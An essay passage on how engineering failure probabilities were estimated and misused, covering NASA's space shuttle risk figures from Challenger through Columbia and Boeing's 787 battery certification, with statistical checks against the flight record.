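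Robert Weatherwax and E. William Colglazier wrote the second study in 1983 for Teledyne Energy Systems and an Air Force laboratory. They complained that the Wiggins study had presented launch data from several missile programmes, then disregarded it and assigned risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction", with no quantitative justification. Their reanalysis of the data suggested a failure rate of around 1 in 100. This was lower than the rate in the Wiggins study's raw record, but ten times the committee's first figure.

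NASA's own analysis, published by the Johnson Space Center in 1985, assigned a probability level to each possible failure listed on its worksheets. It put a fracture of the motor case or its joints at level 2. A separate table translated level 2 into 1 in 100,000 and described it as "remote", meaning so unlikely that one could assume it would not happen. The figure therefore came from a verbal judgement, but anyone who saw only the figure might have assumed that somebody had calculated it.

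Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that NASA required the analysts who did the early shuttle studies to treat its experts' opinions as data, and that these experts estimated the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis of the system.

NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, defended the figure to a committee of the House of Representatives on 4 March 1986, five weeks after the accident. He called a risk of 1 in 1,000 "probably a little pessimistic" and said the actual risk "would be 10 to the minus 5, and that is our design ...". Asked where the number came from, he said NASA had used engineering judgement because it did not feel it had a statistical database.

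A design objective is how safe engineers want a machine to be. It becomes an estimate only with evidence that they achieved it, but in his answer Silveira treated the two as the same. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles, described the same confusion in the programme's early years. NASA had to convince a sceptical Congress and White House that the shuttle would be cheap and routine, and some of its staff came to assess risk "in terms of what was thought acceptable".

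The figure's meaning also changed as people repeated it. On the Johnson worksheet, 1 in 100,000 was the probability of one kind of failure, but Silveira used it for the whole risk under discussion. If a thousand failures could each destroy the shuttle, and each had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the total risk would be about 1 in 100. The shuttle could therefore have been dangerous even if every individual failure was correctly rated "remote." This does not justify the rating for the boosters, because the launch records covered only the boosters.

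### The joint that opened under pressure

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, explained the flaw in the booster joints in a lecture the following year (Feynman, 1987). The casing of each booster came in sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The rings were about a quarter of an inch thick and formed a circle 12 feet across. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the pressure inside the rocket to squash the rings and tighten the seal.

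Instead, the joint opened slightly under pressure, because the wall on either side was only a third as thick and bulged outward. The opening was enough to lift the rings off the surfaces they sealed, so the rubber had to spring back and fill the gap within a fraction of a second to keep the gas in. When Thiokol's engineers asked the rings' manufacturer for advice, it replied that O-rings were not meant for such use and that it could not advise them.

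Before the shuttle first flew, engineers found that the joints in its solid rocket boosters could open under pressure. Thiokol added thin metal shims to hold the joints tighter, but on several flights hot gas still eroded the O-rings or blew past them. The gas reached the rings through holes in the putty meant to protect them, and investigators later found that the leak test was making holes in the putty.

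This was a design flaw, because every booster had joints that opened under pressure. The amount of damage varied with conditions that nobody fully understood, so it could look random from flight to flight. One of these conditions was temperature, since cold makes the rubber seals stiff and slow to spring back and thickens the grease around them.

### Feynman's argument in Appendix F

Feynman's essay *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, published as Appendix F to the commission's 1986 report, begins with the disagreement within NASA over the risk of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

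Feynman based his own estimate on the record of past rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer responsible for protecting the public from stray rockets, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. That count included the first flights of new designs, on which engineers find and correct many mistakes, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature rockets. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, he thought NASA might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100, but probably not 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. The shuttle had two boosters, so its risk of a booster failure was double each of these rates.

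He used judgement, much as the Wiggins committee had, but his adjustments were small and he gave a reason for each. He reduced the historical rate about fourfold, while the Johnson rating was some 4,000 times lower than that rate.

NASA replied that the historical failure rate came from uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that NASA rejected the historical rate while appealing to its own history of successful crewed missions. He then asked why, if engineering judgement was to replace statistics, the engineers' judgement differed so much from the managers'.

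He next argued that if the probability of failure were 1 in 100,000, NASA would see only a long string of perfect flights, whereas a much higher probability would produce troubles and near failures. The shuttle had plenty of these. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later calculation that used such near misses and could have indicated a much higher risk before the accident.

NASA officials had treated the near misses as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials therefore claimed "a safety factor of three" when NASA reviewed Challenger's readiness to fly.

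Feynman compared the O-ring erosion to a crack in a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for heavier loads and flaws in the material. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, so erosion to a third of the radius was evidence that the engineers did not understand the joint, and nobody could rule out three times as much erosion on the next launch.

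NASA had a mathematical model of O-ring erosion. It assumed that the amount of rubber lost varied with the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent that came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some of those data points were twice the fitted value and others were half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted was quite possible from that uncertainty alone. The model had other uncertainties, including the strength of the gas jet, which nobody could predict because it depended on the holes in the putty.

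Feynman also looked at the shuttle's main engines to find out whether the boosters were a special case. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed both for NASA, he asked three engineers and a manager to write down the probability that an engine failure would ruin a flight. Feynman recalled that the engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it and then, when pressed, said he was 100% confident. Appendix F gives a wider range of estimates: 1 in 100,000 from NASA management, 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, 1 in 300 from Marshall's engineers, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant.

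Feynman made his own estimate of the risk from engine flaws that nobody had found yet. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in all, with perhaps 16 serious failures. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so the engineers were clearly fixing problems. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise, or one in 500 engine missions, since an engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission. He treated 1 in 500 as the minimum risk to a mission from unknown problems, before adding the risk from known problems that the engineers had not solved.

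This is rough and depends on the future resembling the recent past. But it starts from the observed rate of surprises, whereas AECL assumed that its testing had left nothing worth counting.

### What 24 flights could show

Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The zero-failure bound for 24 flights is 3 divided by 24, or 1 in 8. NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure. At one flight a day, that would take more than 800 years.

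A record of 24 flights gave little basis for choosing between the competing estimates. The table shows how likely that record would have been under each estimate.

| Assumed risk of loss per flight | Where the figure comes from | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 17 | Two boosters at the worst historical rate in the Wiggins study | 23% |
| 1 in 30 | Two boosters at the best historical rate in the Wiggins study | 44% |
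| 1 in 100 | The working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | The higher overall figure in the Wiggins study | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | 99.98% |

Even at the highest of these rates, the shuttle had about a one in four chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was far more informative. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights is about 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but only 1 in 4,000 if the risk is 1 in 100,000. Silveira was still defending the 1 in 100,000 figure when he spoke to Congress in March 1986.

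The actual risk may have been higher than the engineers thought. Pearlman (2011) cited a newspaper report of an internal NASA study that estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. If those estimates are right, NASA had about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without losing a shuttle.

The bound also assumes that the 25th flight was like the 24 before it, but Challenger launched at 29°F (−2°C), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). The earlier flights provided little information about how the joint's rings would behave in freezing weather. Willoughby had warned about this weakness of testing, but as a reason to distrust statistics rather than to worry about new conditions.

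### Who relied on the figures

The studies' official purpose was to inform the decision on Galileo, and that decision was still pending when Challenger was lost. Galileo was still awaiting launch in 1989, so the pre-accident figures never led to a launch with plutonium on board.

The clearest case of officials using the managers' estimate to argue against a safeguard, and not just to express confidence, comes from Ullian, whose account Feynman retold in his lecture. Ullian had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground controllers could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. He put the danger at about 1 in 100, which he thought high enough to justify the charges. Senior NASA officials told him to leave them off because the shuttle was so safe, and gave the probability of failure as 1 in 100,000. The story is second-hand, and Ullian was a party to the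 dispute.

According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, people at NASA also often quoted probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million casually, without much justification, to support their confidence in a system or a mission. Feynman believed that the managers' optimism had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly, including Christa McAuliffe, the schoolteacher who died on Challenger. He did not know whether the managers meant to reassure the government that paid them or sincerely believed the figure. He inferred both the managers' possible motives and the effect on McAuliffe.

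Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, argues in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that abandoning risk analysis after the General Electric study led NASA to accept an excessively dangerous design. The shuttle's crew sat beside the rockets and had no means of escape, unlike Apollo's crew, who sat above the rockets and could escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also noted that the design requirements did not call for the shuttle to survive a booster failure, and that the system could not detect one in advance.

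None of the three estimates can have shaped the shuttle's basic design, because NASA designed it in the 1970s and the Wiggins study began to appear only in 1979. Jones's argument is about the missing analysis, and a realistic early figure for the boosters could plausibly have strengthened the case for an escape system. But NASA was also short of money and political support, and Jones himself says that the need to cut launch costs forced it to accept more risk. It is impossible to know whether a realistic figure would have changed NASA's decision under those pressures.

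### The decision to launch

The estimates had even less to do with the decision on the night before the flight, and nobody in Feynman's account of that dispute mentions the figure of 1 in 100,000. Thiokol's engineers were worried about the cold and advised Marshall not to launch below 53°F. According to Feynman, they were told that this was an appalling decision and they should think again. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, who never changed their minds, and recommended a launch.

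Earlier reviews of the O-rings were also qualitative. Before each flight, officials considered the damage to the rings and accepted it again. In one NASA presentation, Feynman read that the lack of a good second seal in the joint was "most critical" and, further down the same page, that it was safe to continue flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules, that they had formally classed the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk, and that after enough successful flights the damage seemed normal to them.

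NASA had accepted the joint without a failure rate, but Jones notes that its formal launch process required quantitative data, not merely an engineer's concern, to cancel a flight. Thiokol's engineers had a physical reason to fear the cold and evidence from a handful of damaged rings, but they could not prove that this launch would fail. The review did rely on one number, the safety factor of three, but it was not a probability.

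Even an accurate estimate of 1 in 100 might not have stopped the launch. That figure is an average over all flights, and a manager who had accepted the risk 24 times could have accepted it again. The decision that night depended on the probability that the joint would fail at 29°F, which none of the three Galileo studies had tried to estimate.

NASA's policy of relying on judgement may have done more harm than its probability estimates. The commission repeatedly asked witnesses why nobody had systematically compared O-ring damage with temperature before the launch. IEEE Spectrum links this omission to the policy, which determined what data managers required engineers to collect. That link is an inference, and it explains only part of the failure, because NASA already had the temperatures and O-ring damage from earlier flights. Statisticians later used those data to estimate the risk of a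 cold launch.

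## What later shuttle risk models got right and missed

Before Challenger's last flight, NASA's records were good enough to make a useful estimate of the danger of launching in the cold, but nobody had made one. After the accident, the agency gradually accepted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for the shuttle as a whole. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003. That record provides a limited test of what careful estimates could do.

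### O-ring damage and temperature

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley made the missing estimate in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using data from 23 launches before the accident. Each shuttle had six primary O-rings in the joints at issue, three on each booster. The data gave the temperature at each launch and the number of these rings that hot gas had damaged.

They used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the probability of a yes-or-no event changes with some other quantity. The method assumes that the logarithm of the odds follows a straight line. If p is the probability of damage to at least one ring and T is the temperature in °F, a fit to these flights gives

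ln(p / (1 − p)) = 15.04 − 0.232 × T.

Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about a quarter. The probability of damage is about 9% at 75°F, 75% at 60°F and more than 99.9% at 31°F, the launch temperature the three statisticians used.

A damaged ring would not necessarily destroy the shuttle, because the gas also had to get past a second ring. The statisticians estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. Unlike an average over all flights, these estimates would have given managers a specific reason to wait.

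The estimate's weakness is that it depends on the line staying straight for 22 degrees below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Jackson reanalysed the data and calculated that at 36°F about four of the six rings would be damaged, with a 95% confidence interval of one to six. That is very imprecise, but even the lower end means a damaged ring, which was reason enough to wait for warmer weather.

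A teaching text from the University of Waterloo, based on the 1989 paper, uses the three-hour teleconference on the night before the launch to show the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. According to Jackson, Thiokol had left out every launch without O-ring damage. The remaining flights could show whether colder flights had more damage, but not how many warm flights had none. The statisticians had the benefit of hindsight, but Thiokol's engineers already suspected the cold, so they would have known which variable to examine.

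### Estimates of loss per flight

Planning Research Corp. completed NASA's next risk estimate for the whole vehicle in December 1988, again for the launch of the Galileo probe and its plutonium. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company estimated a 1 in 78 chance of losing a shuttle between launch and the release of its payload, with an uncertainty of a factor of 2. The analysts carried their uncertainty about each component through to the final result, unlike the staff who produced NASA's 1985 figure.

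According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, two trial studies that applied the method to shuttle subsystems at about the same time found important failure scenarios that NASA's earlier analyses had missed. The studies also found that items rated below the top level of criticality could contribute as much as 30% of the risk. In one subsystem, the auxiliary power units, extra backups could increase the danger because each unit might leak flammable fuel.

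In 1995, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) made the first attempt at a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a complete mission. It estimated the risk at between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76. *Reliability Analysis Technique Comparison, as Applied to the Space Shuttle* (Keisner, 2003) gives the central estimate as 1 in 131. The table compares this figure with other estimates and shows how likely the shuttle's actual record would be if every flight had carried the risk each one gives.

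| Assessment | Estimated risk per flight | Stated range | Chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, Galileo, launch to payload release | 1 in 78 | 1 in 156 to 1 in 39 | 27% |
| 1995, whole mission | 1 in 131 | 1 in 230 to 1 in 76 | 19% |
| 1998, limited scope | 1 in 234 | not given | 9% |
| 2006, whole mission | 1 in 67 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 45 | 27% |
| 2009, whole mission | 1 in 85 | 1 in 123 to 1 in 59 | 26% |

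The shuttle's actual loss rate was 1 in 67.5 flights. All five estimates are far closer to that than the managers' 1 in 100,000, and the flight record fits most of them about equally well.

The figures are hard to compare because they cover different hazards. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reported that SAIC had reduced its estimate from 1 in 78 to 1 in 248 after improvements to the shuttle. A National Academies table also lists 1 in 248, but as one of two parts that add up to 1 in 145, so the newspaper's figure probably covered only part of a mission.

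The 1995 figure of 1 in 131 in the same table left out most of the danger from meteoroids and orbital debris. Adding a risk of 1 in 200 for these raised the total to 1 in 79. The National Academies thought NASA had put much less effort into understanding this hazard than into comparable ones, such as engine failure.

Keisner found what looked like an arithmetical error in the 1995 fault tree. Five causes of one kind of engine failure, joined by an OR gate, each had a probability of about 1 in 4,000, but the tree gave the failure itself about the same probability. He thought that adding them properly would raise the total risk to 1 in 110. His sum assumes that the five causes are independent. The original figure could be right if the causes mostly trace back to the same underlying events, as their nearly identical probabilities suggest they may.

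### The heat-shield tiles

The most useful of the early studies covered only the thousands of tiles that protected the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew, from the heat of re-entry. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and her student Paul Fischbeck analysed the tiles for NASA, which received their report in December 1990, according to Stanford News.

They divided the orbiter's surface into zones, as they explained in *Risk management for the tiles of the space shuttle* (1994). For each zone they estimated four probabilities:

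1. A tile comes off, because debris hits it or its bond is poor.
2. Neighbouring tiles follow once the first has gone.
3. Heat burns through the skin, given the size of the bare patch.
4. The burn-through disables something vital beneath the skin.

All but the first are conditional probabilities, so the model represented the physical sequence of an accident instead of treating each tile in isolation. It also included maintenance mistakes, such as letting the adhesive dry before pressing a tile into place.

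Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck attributed about 10% of the shuttle's total risk to the black tiles on its underside. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the tile risk, so the average tile in that group carried about 32 times the risk of the average tile outside it. Some of the riskiest tiles were outside the hottest areas, because the risk depended on what lay beneath a tile as well as on heat. NASA could use this ranking to decide which bonds to inspect, even if the 10% estimate was inaccurate.

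Only two tiles had failed in flight by then. One had a weak bond, and the other was hit by debris, probably insulating foam from the large external fuel tank. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* recommended inspecting the most critical bonds and strengthening the insulation on the tank and boosters. The two analysts calculated that such improvements could reduce the risk from tile failure by about 70%, which by their figures would have reduced the shuttle's total risk by only about 7%.

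NASA acted on the report. According to Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster*, the Kennedy Space Center ran special tests on the critical zones, and Paté-Cornell was told that the Marshall Space Flight Center had reinforced the foam's attachment.

### Foam before the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after lift-off, a large piece of foam broke off Columbia's tank and hit the orbiter's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers at the Johnson Space Center refused, so the engineers had to use a mathematical tool called Crater. As Keisner recounts, they expected some local heat damage but could not give a probability of structural damage, and managers decided the strike was a matter for maintenance after landing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its leading edge and melted the aluminium inside. The orbiter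 broke up, killing its crew of seven.

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had identified the mechanism twelve years earlier, but they had not predicted the Columbia accident. They had studied the shuttle's tiles, whereas the foam broke through the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's leading edge.

NASA's broader models gave debris strikes less prominence. The upper levels of the 1995 fault tree had branches for the engines, the boosters, the orbiter, the external tank and landing, but none for debris. The estimated probability of failure was about 1 in 5,200 for the external tank and about 1 in 840 for the orbiter's thermal protection. The second estimate may have included debris hits on tiles. But a tree that divides the shuttle by component has no obvious place for an accident in which the tank works as intended and still sheds foam that destroys the wing.

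Dividing the work between NASA centres made this harder to correct. Marshall managed the tank and Kennedy the tiles, and it took a chemical analysis of the cavity left by a missing tile to establish the link between them. In the late 1990s NASA began a new PRA with one team at Johnson for the orbiter and another at Marshall for the tank, engines and boosters. In 2001, two years before Columbia's last flight, Paté-Cornell and Dillon warned that dividing the shuttle into modules at the start could hide dependencies between them, such as foam from the tank hitting the tiles. The software for the new model could not yet properly handle external events or common causes of failure.

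The hazard had also changed in the late 1990s, when a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the foam. This unexpectedly increased debris strikes and raised the total risk of losing a crew by about 80%, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). Although the 80% figure comes from a later reconstruction, it shows the problem with relying on earlier flights, since even a perfect estimate of foam damage from the early 1990s would have been out of date after the change.

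After the accident NASA modelled debris directly. Gómez, in *Space Shuttle Debris Transport*, gives the structure of the calculation:

Pr(failure) = Pr(release) × Pr(impact, given release) × Pr(excessive damage, given release and impact).

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had used the same kind of chain in 1990. In NASA's 2006 assessment, debris during ascent became the largest single risk, at 1 in 250 per flight.

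### Why the estimates moved towards the record

Between 1995 and 2006, the estimated risk for a whole mission roughly doubled, from 1 in 131 to 1 in 67, which is almost exactly the rate at which NASA lost shuttles. Two hazards can account for nearly all of the increase. The 2006 assessment put the risk from ascent debris at 1 in 250, and the risk from meteoroids and orbital debris at 1 in 320. Without them, its total would be about 1 in 128.

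This is only a rough comparison, because analysts revised many other entries and the 1995 model may have included some debris hits. Flight data improved the later models. NASA's analysts used records of shuttle failures to update general failure rates for valves, pumps and similar parts, and used landing and simulator data to update their estimate of crew error. These revisions raised some entries and lowered others, but the large increase came from giving proper weight to hazards that the earlier model had mostly omitted, which NASA did for foam only after losing Columbia.

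The total then fell to 1 in 85 in the 2009 assessment, which Hamlin, Canga and colleagues describe in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. NASA had reduced foam loss and begun inspecting orbiters in space, with plans to repair a damaged one or rescue its crew. The estimated risk from ascent debris fell by about 70%, to 1 in 840, and the analysts credited the two kinds of improvement equally.

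### The early flights in hindsight

NASA later used its final model to estimate how dangerous the shuttle had been on earlier flights. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Boyer, 2018) compares the method to peeling an onion. Analysts start with the final design and undo the changes one at a time, recalculating the risk after each one.

The estimated risks were much higher than anyone at NASA had said in public at the time. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce an estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight, in 1981, which is close to the 1 in 9 and 1 in 10 that Pearlman cited for the first 25 flights. By the end of the programme, the estimate was about 1 in 90.

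*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents made those causes obvious, and sometimes rose when NASA traded safety margin for performance. Even the redesign after Challenger reduced the total risk by only about 40%.

Benjamin and colleagues then asked how much of the early risk a good PRA would have revealed. They recalculated the history as if neither accident had happened, giving booster failure and ascent debris the low probabilities NASA assigned them at the end of the programme. By this calculation, the actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have predicted. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, the PRA estimate would have been about 1 in 50.

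That would still have been a far better guide than 1 in 100,000. The calculation may also underestimate what analysts could have known in January 1986. It assumes they would have rated the original boosters as safe as the redesigned ones, but they had the failure record of earlier rockets, and NASA had seen repeated O-ring damage. An analyst who used that evidence would have arrived at a higher figure. Foam is different because far less evidence about it existed then.

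The shuttle was not unusual in this respect. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, write that new launchers have failed much more often in their early flights than PRAs predicted. PRAs usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and experience have removed many of its early faults. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and three times for the American Atlas. The two were almost equal for the Delta, because its designers started from the Thor rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

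In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding blame much of the optimism in the shuttle studies on leaving out human causes, such as engineering errors and inadequate testing. This is plausible, since a design flaw is always somebody's mistake. But an analyst would still not know which mistake to put in the model, and nobody would have identified the foam as a hazard by adding a general allowance for human error.

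### What two losses can confirm

If the risk had been the same on every flight, two losses in 135 flights would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate between roughly 1 in 550 and 1 in 19. That range excludes even 1 in 1,000, a rate at which the chance of two or more losses would be less than 1%. It includes both 1 in 67 and 1 in 131, and the flight record cannot show which was the better estimate.

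The apparent agreement is weaker still because the risk changed over time. Hamlin and colleagues compared their estimate of 1 in 85 with the two losses in the first 129 flights, or 1 in 65, and concluded that the model agreed closely with history. But their estimate was for the shuttle of 2009, after NASA had redesigned the booster joints and reduced the loss of foam. Both losses happened before the relevant repair. The only direct evidence for the repaired shuttle is the 22 flights after Columbia, all without a loss, which give a zero-failure bound of about 1 in 7.

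The record doesn't confirm the estimates made in hindsight either. The figures that Pearlman cited imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but NASA lost one shuttle. If the figures were right, the chance of one loss or none would be about 25%, so they could be right, but they could also be too high. They also depend on the final model being complete. If the shuttle had a serious flaw that never caused an accident and that nobody discovered, undoing the design changes in the model would not reveal it.

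The two shuttle losses provide even less evidence about the causes that the model ranked highest. In 2009, meteoroids and orbital debris accounted for 31% of the total estimated risk and catastrophic engine failure for 13%, though neither had ever destroyed a shuttle. Ascent debris and the booster motors, which had caused the two losses, together accounted for only 16%. That ranking is reasonable because NASA had tried to fix the flaws behind both losses, but there were no further losses to test it against before the shuttle retired in 2011.

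## The Boeing 787 battery and a failure rate that could be checked

An airliner fleet flies far more than the shuttle did, and sixteen months of service were enough to discredit one of Boeing's estimates for the 787. Boeing had predicted that one of the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke at most about once in 10 million flight hours. This happened twice in nine days in January 2013, when the fleet had flown about 52,000 hours in total.

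On 7 January, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston, after the passengers and crew had left. A mechanic found heavy smoke and two small flames coming from a battery case. On 16 January, a battery overheated on an All Nippon Airways 787 as it climbed over Japan. The pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, and four passengers suffered minor injuries during the evacuation. Regulators then grounded the 787. The main account of the estimate is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Boston fire, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

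### A new kind of battery for an airliner

Each 787 has two identical batteries. The main battery powers selected equipment in normal operation and after failures. The other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. Each battery weighs 62 pounds (28 kg) and has eight cells in an aluminium case, each containing a flammable liquid. If a cell gets hot enough, its own reactions produce more heat, and its temperature and pressure rise out of control, which is called thermal runaway. The cell then vents, releasing hot gas and liquid, and may heat neighbouring cells enough to make them do the same.

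Boeing hired the French company Thales to design this part of the electrical system, and Thales hired GS Yuasa, of Kyoto, to design and make the batteries. When Boeing told the FAA of its plans in 2004, no large airliner had rechargeable lithium-ion batteries permanently installed. The FAA decided that its existing rules did not cover the dangers of these batteries. In 2006 it noted that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to internal failures leading to thermal runaway, and in 2007 it set nine special conditions for the 787.

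The second condition required a design that ruled out self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure. The sixth required protection against the most heat that a short circuit in the battery or any of its cells could produce. Neither condition made an exception for failures that Boeing could show to be extremely remote, although two others did. The FAA had therefore identified the hazard more than five years before the Boston fire.

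### The evidence for 1 in 10 million

Boeing's safety assessment of September 2009 rated two battery hazards, smoke with fire as catastrophic and venting or smoke without fire as hazardous. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and it required strong protection against overcharging. It listed an internal short circuit, in which current leaks between a cell's electrodes, as one cause of venting without fire.

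To estimate how often a battery would vent, Boeing used GS Yuasa's records of about 14,000 large industrial cells with a similar design. None had vented or leaked. GS Yuasa calculated a failure rate from these records, adjusted it for the cells' different capacity, and assumed the conditions of use were similar. The result was about 1 failure in 10 million flight hours, which was also the maximum rate allowed for a hazardous failure.

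The amount of data may have been adequate, unlike AECL's 2,700 hours or NASA's 24 flights. For a battery of eight cells to vent no more than once in 10 million hours, each cell can fail only about once in 80 million hours. The zero-failure bound reaches that rate after 240 million cell-hours without a failure, which 14,000 cells would accumulate in about two years of continuous use.

It was much less clear that those hours applied to an airliner. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the stresses on the industrial cells with those on the 787's. Industrial cells do not go through repeated changes of altitude, for example, and such stresses can raise a failure rate or cause new kinds of failure. GS Yuasa argued that the rate depended mostly on a cell's mechanical design and manufacture, and that differences in chemistry could change the effect of a failure but not its probability.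 Even if that was right, Boeing still had to determine that effect.

The companies also had experience with the actual battery. In November 2006 a development battery caught fire at Securaplane, the firm that made the charger. Investigators suspected a short circuit in one cell, followed by overcharging of another. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system, and the companies blamed a short circuit caused by repeated over-discharging and fast recharging. GS Yuasa and Thales added protective circuits after each event. Because both batteries had been charged abnormally, the two failures could arguably be left out of a rate for normal service. But they suggested that this design could fail in a way that none of the 14,000 industrial cells had.

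### The nail test

Boeing did not put a number on its most important assumption, that if one cell short-circuited and vented, the other seven would not. The main evidence was a test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery, causing a short circuit. The cell released smoke, and its neighbours became warmer but did not vent.

Boeing in effect set the probability of spreading after a short circuit to zero. By the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound, a single test without spreading rules out only probabilities above 95%. The companies said they had done other nail tests on batteries, but the NTSB had no records of them to review.

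GS Yuasa had also tested a preproduction battery at about the temperature of the equipment bay in flight, but without the ground wire that connects the case to the aircraft. The battery's maximum operating temperature was 158°F (70°C). After the two incidents, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing company, did two more nail tests for the NTSB, and Japan's investigators commissioned three.

| Test | Ground wire | Temperature | Did runaway spread? |
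|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | about 50–59°F | No |
| UL | Yes | 52–57°F | No |
| UL | No | 158°F | Yes, to all cells |
| Japan | No | 86°F | No |
| Japan | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | 158°F | Yes |

The two tests at 86°F suggest that grounding makes spreading more likely, and the three ungrounded tests suggest that heat does too. *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014), the Japan Transport Safety Board's report on the Takamatsu incident, explains the effect of grounding. A swollen cell can touch the metal bar that holds the cells in place, which lets a large current flow through the case and create arcs that heat the other cells. But grounding is not the whole explanation, because UL's hot battery failed completely without a ground wire.

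The assumption also determined how Boeing classified the hazard. If a short circuit in one cell could set the battery on fire, a single failure could have an effect that Boeing itself rated catastrophic. FAA policy does not allow that, however rare the failure, so even a correct estimate of 1 in 10 million would not have made the design acceptable.

### Two events where 0.005 were expected

By the day of the Takamatsu incident, the fleet of 50 aircraft had flown 51,662 hours. At Boeing's predicted rate, the expected number of events, λ, was

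λ = 51,662 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 0.005.

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of any number of events that occur independently at a constant average rate. The chance of no events is e^(−λ), and the chance of exactly one is λe^(−λ). Therefore

Pr(two or more) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) ≈ λ²/2 ≈ 0.000013,

or about 1 in 75,000. If Boeing meant the rate to apply to each of the two batteries separately, the expected number doubles and the probability rises to about 1 in 19,000.

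In February 2013 Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, made the comparison without the Poisson calculation. According to AIN's *U.S. Authorities Find 787's Certification Assumptions Unsound* (2013), she concluded that the assumptions behind the battery's certification "must be reconsidered". Boeing responded that the 787 had gone through a rigorous test programme, in a statement reproduced in Skies' *NTSB identifies origin of 787 battery fire*. At a hearing in April, Michael Sinnett, Boeing's chief project engineer for the 787, defended the assumptions. AIN's *Boeing, FAA Describe 787 Battery Certification Process* (2013) quotes him saying that such an event early in a fleet's life "doesn't automatically change our assumptions".

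He was right in principle, because a rare failure can happen on the first day as easily as on any other. The chance of at least one event by then was about 1 in 200, and an airliner has so many parts that one will occasionally fail improbably early. Two events are much harder to explain that way. Even if engineers had made 1,000 such predictions and all were correct, the chance of seeing a result this unlikely in any of them would be only about 1 in 75.

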